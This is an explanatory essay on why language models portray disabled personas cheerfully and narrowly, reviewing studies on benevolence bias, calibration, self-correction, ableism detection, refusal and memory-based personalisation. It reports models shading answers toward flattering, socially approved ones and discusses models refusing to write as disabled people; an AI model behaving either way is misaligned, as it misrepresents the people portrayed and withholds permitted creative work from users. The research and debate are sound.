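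Comparing the model's posts with the gardening posts would show whether reading flattering portrayals does any harm compared with reading nothing about blindness. Comparing them with the expanded versions would show whether leaving out work and leisure matters. The real posts would test the worry that honest accounts of hardship make matters worse.

The experiment would need many more people than Taheri and colleagues had. If half the readers of the gardening posts chose the blind applicant, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% among readers of the model's posts. With 40 per group, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 percentage points, far more than anyone should expect from ten short posts. Even in a large experiment, finding no difference would be evidence against a quick effect but would not rule out one that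 builds up over years of reading.

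## Why models write this way, and what changes it

Developers who want more varied portrayals of disabled people need to know what produces the current ones, because the remedy depends on the cause. One possible cause is the training text, since nondisabled people probably wrote most of what models learn about disability. Another is post-training, which rewards agreeable answers. A third is the prompt, because researchers asked for self-introductions, and people tend to introduce themselves cheerfully. Several of these causes may affect the same post.

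### Training text

Park and colleagues point out that models learn largely from the internet and therefore often reflect prevailing attitudes towards disabled people. Bombieri and colleagues think this probably explains why their disabled personas used more sad words and fewer joyful ones than their generic personas. Neither team tested the explanation, and the best evidence is indirect. When Wang and colleagues had models answer as people with impaired vision, the answers were more like those of outsiders imitating people with impaired vision than those of people who have it.

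Training text could also explain why the personas' posts cover so few topics. A sighted journalist usually mentions that someone is blind only when the article is about blindness, so a model would learn to associate the word "blind" with canes and accessibility more than with mortgages. More writing by disabled people wouldn't automatically correct this, because a blind man who writes about his mortgage has no reason to mention that he is blind.

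The cheerfulness is harder to explain as imitation of training text. BERT and GPT-2, which learned almost entirely by predicting text, tended to produce gloomier words when a sentence mentioned disability. The web has plenty of both inspiring and sad stories about disabled people, so a model that simply imitated it should produce a mixture, but GPT-4o-mini's posts were 99.72% positive.

Some of the vocabulary isn't specific to disability either. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examined how models describe themselves when writing as people of various races and genders. The words typical of their descriptions as Black men included "resilience", "strength", "proud" and "community", all of which also appeared often in the posts by disabled personas. Models may have a general way of writing as members of marginalised groups.

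### Post-training and benevolence bias

Bombieri and colleagues attribute the cheerfulness mainly to post-training and to the safeguards that companies add. They suggest that raters or filters may treat negative text about disabled people as undesirable, so models learn to "err on the side of positivity". This is plausible, since a rater comparing a proud post by a blind persona with a bitter one might well prefer the proud one, if only because the bitter one could look like an insult to blind people. But Bombieri and colleagues tested only finished models, so they couldn't see what post-training had changed.

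One way to find out why models write this way is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Li and colleagues did this to study what they call benevolence bias, a tendency to choose the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer. Their study was not about disability. Its 406 questions came from three large surveys of political and social attitudes and an international experiment on risky choices. For each question, a model received a real respondent's profile and had to predict which of the listed answers that person had chosen.

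The researchers sorted the questions into six categories, including social desirability (presenting oneself in a way others approve of), harm aversion and emotional softening. They ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent and gave them evenly spaced weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for four options). The bias score is the average weight of the model's answers minus the average weight of real people's answers.

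Suppose real people divide equally among the four options, so their average is 0.625. If the model chooses the options 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, its average is 0.75 and its bias is 0.125. That is the same as moving half of all answers one step towards the benevolent end. A bias of zero means the averages match, although the model may still give the wrong answers for individual people.

The average bias across all models and categories was only 0.027, but it was larger for social desirability (0.059) and harm aversion (0.066). These averages cover 18 models, although the main table lists 23. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, which Bombieri and colleagues used, and two newer models.

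| Category | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | 0.110 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Harm aversion | 0.140 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Emotional softening | 0.080 | −0.029 | −0.007 |
| Prosociality | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Benevolent interpretation | −0.015 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.014 | −0.014 | −0.019 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest score of any listed model in the first three rows, but its emotional softening is an exception, since the average across models was only 0.001. That average should be well above zero if post-training generally made models play down painful feelings. The results fit better with models presenting people as respectable and careful than with models presenting everyone as happy.

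Li and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at five sizes. The post-trained version had a higher average bias at four sizes, with the largest increase in the largest model, and a slightly lower one at the fifth. The researchers conclude that the bias enters mainly during post-training.

This is good evidence that post-training can cause such a bias, but it comes from one family of models. Base models also follow instructions unreliably, so some may have scored near zero by answering haphazardly rather than by representing people well. Companies don't publish their full training methods, so the study couldn't identify which part of post-training was responsible.

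Li and colleagues also rewrote the profiles so that the respondents were selfish and tolerant of harm. Three models then gave less benevolent answers in some categories, including emotional softening. But in social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, their answers never became less benevolent than those of average real people. A model can probably write a sad blind persona on request, but it may be less able to write an unlikeable one who, like the blind Reddit user, admits to having hated every blind classmate. This is a guess, because the study used only multiple-choice questions. The researchers say that free writing needs a separate study, since benevolence might show there in the wording or in the topics a model avoids.

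### The request for an introduction

In every prompt, *Shiny Stories* asked for a post "introducing yourself", and few people complain when introducing themselves to strangers. The disabled Reddit users mostly hadn't been asked to introduce themselves, which may explain some of the difference in tone. GPT-4o-mini's less positive questionnaire answers also suggest that the task affects tone.

A sixth of the prompts told the persona to ask the community a question or request a suggestion, which is also a common reason for posting on Reddit. GPT-4o-mini wrote only one negative post as a disabled persona, so at least 59 of its 60 requests for advice were positive. Asking for help didn't make its posts sound troubled, at least when the prompt also asked for an introduction.

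The role a prompt gives the model also affects the bias. Li and colleagues compared three versions of their survey task and found the most bias when models answered as themselves, less when they played a respondent, and the least when they predicted which answer the respondent would choose. "Imagine you are a person with blindness" is role-play, so asking "What would this person probably write?" might produce a less flattering post. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because models leaned towards benevolent answers in all three versions.

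A proper test would combine these comparisons. Mistral has released both the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral, so researchers could have each version continue the openings of a blind person's introduction, complaint and request for advice, then compare the results with real posts of each kind. Until someone does this, the most reasonable view is that post-training and the request for an introduction together explain most of the cheerfulness, while training text explains more of the choice of topics. There is too little evidence to say how much each contributes.

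### Adjusting the probabilities

Li and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining, which they call contrastive calibration. They ask the model each question twice, once with a detailed persona and once with only the words "You are a survey respondent." The second set of answers shows what the model tends to choose by default. They then reduce the probability of each answer according to how strongly the model favours it by default:

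corrected probability of an answer ∝ (probability with the persona) ÷ (probability with the neutral prompt)^α

The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Suppose a question asks whether someone is satisfied with life. With the persona, the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. With the neutral prompt, it gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%. At α = 0.5, the calculation is:

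- **Yes:** 0.8 ÷ √0.9 = 0.843
- **No:** 0.2 ÷ √0.1 = 0.632

These add up to 1.475, so the corrected probabilities are about 57% for "yes" and 43% for "no". At α = 1, "yes" falls to 31%. The full correction changes the prediction from probably satisfied to probably not satisfied, just because the persona made "no" more likely than it was by default.

A strength of about 0.5 brought one model's averages in all six categories close to those of real people, while full strength pushed several categories too far. The same setting worked well for a second model. By comparison, changing the temperature moved a category's average bias by no more than 0.01.

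The method could make stereotypes about disability worse, because it exaggerates how a persona differs from the default. Suppose a model gives a disabled persona a 50% chance of having no job and a neutral persona a 10% chance. At α = 0.5, the method raises the disabled persona's figure to 75%, which is above the official figure of about 62% for disabled Americans of working age. If a model makes disabled personas less satisfied than neutral ones, the method would tend to widen that gap too. Anyone using it for disability would need to check the results against good survey data from disabled people.

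The method also depends on a short list of possible answers. A social media post has no such list, so the method can't simply replace a cheerful post with a more realistic one.

### Instructions and second thoughts

Ordinary users can't adjust a model's probabilities, but they can add an instruction. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) tested this on advice about accessibility. They asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to disabled people, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. The best model, GPT-4.1, covered 64% of them on average. Most answers mentioned vision and mobility, but far fewer mentioned speech.

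The researchers then gave four smaller models a prompt that listed all nine kinds, asked for practical advice on each where relevant, and told the models to avoid stereotypes. Coverage rose by only three to five percentage points, or less than half a category per answer. That is surprisingly little, given that the prompt named everything the researchers were going to count, though a limit on the length of answers may have kept the increase small. The experiment measured only whether the models' advice covered each group, not how they portrayed anyone, so it can't show whether a similar instruction would improve a story about a blind teacher.

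Another approach is to prompt the model to avoid or correct bias. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), which compares ways of reducing bias, describes two such prompts. One adds a warning about a particular bias, such as disability bias, to the user's question. The other, called self-reflection, has the model rewrite its first answer to remove any bias. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that self-correction worked more consistently when the instructions and feedback were explicit. The study used a standard set of multiple-choice questions that only partly covers disability.

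Self-reflection can also increase bias. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on twelve social categories. Reflection reduced bias overall but regularly increased it in some categories, so it may not help with disability even when the average result is good.

Li and colleagues tried a version aimed at benevolence. After a model answered as a respondent, they asked it whether the answer reflected "this person's background, or your own preference". The models took back many of their most benevolent answers but still leaned the same way. Letting models reason before answering also reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

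Most of these prompts ask the model to check for prejudice, and it may not flag its own flattering post as prejudiced. A warning about disability bias could even make the post more flattering, if the model takes "unbiased" to mean "positive". It might be more useful to ask whether the model would write the same things about someone who isn't disabled. No published study seems to have tried this on posts that models write as disabled people.

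### Can models recognise ableism?

Asking a model to check its own or another model's text works only if the checker recognises condescension. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, mostly from social media. About two-thirds of the ableist comments were indirect, such as telling someone they are brave for living with a disability. Four language models and 130 disabled people rated the comments. Three of the models tended to rate comments, especially the harmless ones, as more ableist than the disabled people did. Phutane and colleagues' detector for hiring conversations also raises many false alarms.

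Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. They liked that the explanations were short and identified common insults, but found them generic, clinical and judgmental. They wanted explanations that would teach readers and help them empathise with disabled people.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) got a more favourable result. They had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people doing a job or completing a task, and kept generating stories until most of a small group of disabled testers found them ableist. GPT-4o and 110 disabled people then marked the ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. More than 100 other disabled people compared the two sets of comments without knowing that one came from humans. They agreed with both about equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's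 set overall, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference.

The researchers made the human set by merging many people's comments, using GPT-4o for first drafts and then restoring the participants' wording by hand. Participants praised the AI's comments for their consistency, which a merged set is likely to lack. Readers preferred GPT-4o's comments to this particular set, but would not necessarily prefer them to a good disabled editor's.

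The two studies are compatible, because people can find an explanation rather cold and still prefer it to a less tidy one. Phutane's participants criticized explanations of mostly hostile comments, while Smith's chose between two sets of notes on a story.

Smith and colleagues' examples also show how corrections can address praise. In one story, Emily, a blind woman, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as she smells her freshly brewed coffee. A third of the participants who assessed this line considered it ableist, because making coffee is hardly an achievement. The researchers suggest that she could feel calm instead. In another story, colleagues are impressed by an autistic programmer and gather round to learn from her. In the human correction, she solves the problem and offers to teach them. GPT-4o tended to make smaller corrections, such as changing "exceptional focus" to "keen focus",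 which makes the praise milder but leaves the story much the same.

More recent models may not be better judges. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, examined 900 questions that developers use to test models' common sense. One question is what a light breakfast before work would help to avoid, and the official answer is a full stomach. For someone with long COVID, indigestion may be a more likely answer. About 15% of the questions drew an objection from at least one annotator with a relevant disability. When the researchers asked GPT-5 and two older models to find these questions, the models did little better than guessing.

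The annotators' labels may be part of the problem. Two annotators with the same disability often disagreed, and no such pair both objected to more than 2% of the questions in any of the three tests. No model can match such labels well, just as no model could have satisfied all the DisaBench annotators who disagreed about pity.

### Whose idea of ableism?

Disagreement grows when people come from different countries. For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) translated 100 comments from the earlier collection into Hindi and compared ratings by disabled people in the United States and India with those of eight models. These are the average ableism ratings, from 0 to 10, for the ableist comments in English.

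| Rater | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Four Indian models | 4.0 to 7.0 |
| Disabled people in India | 7.0 |
| Disabled people in the United States | 6.5 |

The American models rated the comments as more ableist than either group of people did. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the Indian models underestimated ableism, but two of the four gave ratings very close to the Indian participants' average. All eight models rated ableist comments as less ableist in Hindi than in English.

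The reasons matter more here than the scores. The American models often used ideas such as inspiration porn. The Indian participants hardly mentioned these, paid more attention to the speaker's intentions, and emphasised resilience as an answer to pity and charity. A filter that deleted "resilient" from every description of a disabled person would therefore remove a word that some disabled people in India use to counter condescension. There were only 45 Indian participants, some of whom the researchers found through personal contacts, so they can't be assumed to represent the country. But their answers are enough to show that an American list of compliments to avoid doesn't apply everywhere.

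### A job in every story

Portrayals of disabled people contain too little work and hardship. Telling a model to include a job and a difficulty whenever it writes about a disabled person might improve each story, but the stories would create a new stereotype because they would all follow the same pattern.

Suppose a publisher asks for 100 stories about disabled adults of working age. Under this rule, all 100 characters would have jobs, although most disabled Americans of that age don't. The stories would leave out people who can't find work or are too ill to do it. If every character also had a bad day because of a broken lift, the stories would be as predictable as the ones about pride and community. The rule also applies only to disabled characters, so it still treats them as a special case whose stories must include certain standard details.

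Requiring hardship might even reinforce the story of challenge, growth and acceptance. A model that tends to end on a hopeful note would have to introduce a difficulty and would then probably resolve it. The publisher would get more stories of triumph over adversity, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

It would be better to vary the whole collection. The publisher could first choose jobs, hobbies, moods and faults for 100 characters, and only then choose which of them are disabled. Some would be out of work, and a few would be dull or unkind. An editor could then check whether the disability dominates the story, as it did when GPT attributed a scholar's entire career to her deafness. The characters need to differ from one another, but the stories don't have to match employment statistics.

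This doesn't help with a single story, because one character can't represent a range. If the user gives no details, the model's choice will be somewhat arbitrary, but the model can still avoid making the same choice every time.

### Refusing to write as a group

A model could also decline to write as "a person with blindness" because no one can speak for all blind people. Bombieri and colleagues mention that safeguards already block some questions that might be offensive. Refusing is well justified in a simulated survey, because a company that wants to know what blind customers think should ask them, and a confident imitation could lead the company to skip those interviews.

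Elsewhere, refusal would often do more harm than good. A novelist may need a blind character, and a blind user may want a first draft of a post. If the model wrote as "a person" but refused to write as "a blind person", disabled people would disappear from its stories altogether, a greater omission than leaving out their hobbies. A refusal could also suggest that blindness is an improper subject.

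A partial refusal makes more sense. The model could write the post and add a note that it portrays one invented person, or first prompt the user for a few details. "A blind bus planner who has just missed a promotion" gives the model much more information than "a person with blindness". Such details reduce the need for stereotypes but don't remove it, because the model would still have to fill in the rest. Researchers don't seem to have compared refusals, warnings and requests for details, so it isn't clear which of them disabled users would prefer.

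### Writing for one person

Bombieri and colleagues think real progress will require models to adapt to the individual, because current methods for reducing bias consider only the category a person belongs to. Since disabled people differ in how they react to the same praise, no general rule can satisfy all of them. But a model can adapt to someone only if it knows something about them, so the user may have to disclose a disability to a company.

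For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many described what they needed instead of naming a diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant to avoid unnecessary punctuation because of a screen reader. Another asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never mentioned the condition that makes them necessary.

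Naming a diagnosis didn't always help. An assistant that had been told about one participant's muscular dystrophy suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another warned someone who can't stand about standing up too quickly. Halevy and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models that the person in a question had a particular disability. The models often didn't change their answers where disabled annotators thought they should, although the annotators disagreed enough to make the exact scores unreliable.

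Models can also give a diagnosis too much weight, as when they advised autistic users to stay at home. One of Taheri's participants had described themselves in a biography as an author "with" multiple sclerosis, and a writing assistant suggested changing "with" to "despite having". The participant is proud to be disabled, which the assistant couldn't infer from the diagnosis, and disliked the implication that the illness was an obstacle to writing.

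Many assistants now remember what users tell them in earlier conversations. Seven of the 12 participants liked this because they didn't have to keep explaining themselves, which matters a lot to someone who types slowly. But assistants also used the information where it wasn't relevant. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, the assistant ended every suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap. The stories have the same fault of letting a single fact about disability dominate everything else.

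Participants differed over privacy partly because some thought about the assistant and others about the company behind it. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than a person, because the assistant wouldn't judge them. Three were more concerned about the company that stores the conversation, and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. One participant wondered whether an AI company had rejected their internship application after looking at conversations about their difficulties. There was no evidence that it had, though an applicant has no way to check.

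A survey that Taheri and colleagues cite shows how much storage and sharing matter to users. In it, 60% of respondents would rather have an AI than a person read them a sensitive document if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. Another study they cite examined the stored memories of 80 ChatGPT users and found health information in 35% of the accounts. The system had created 96% of the memories without being asked.

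The interviews involved only 12 people, several of whom worked in technology, so they don't show how common these views are. They do suggest a more modest kind of personalisation than building a profile of each user's disability. Participants wanted to see what the assistant had stored, limit how long it kept the information and control who could read it. Eight discussed a button for choosing whether to save each message, and four of them rejected it, partly because nobody can know in advance when a fact will be relevant.

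To write a single piece, the assistant may not need to know the user's diagnosis or remember anything about them. A deaf man who wants a post about his week can tell it that his train was late, his daughter won a chess game and the interpreter didn't turn up, and whether he wants to sound angry or amused. The assistant can then write the post without guessing what deaf people are like.
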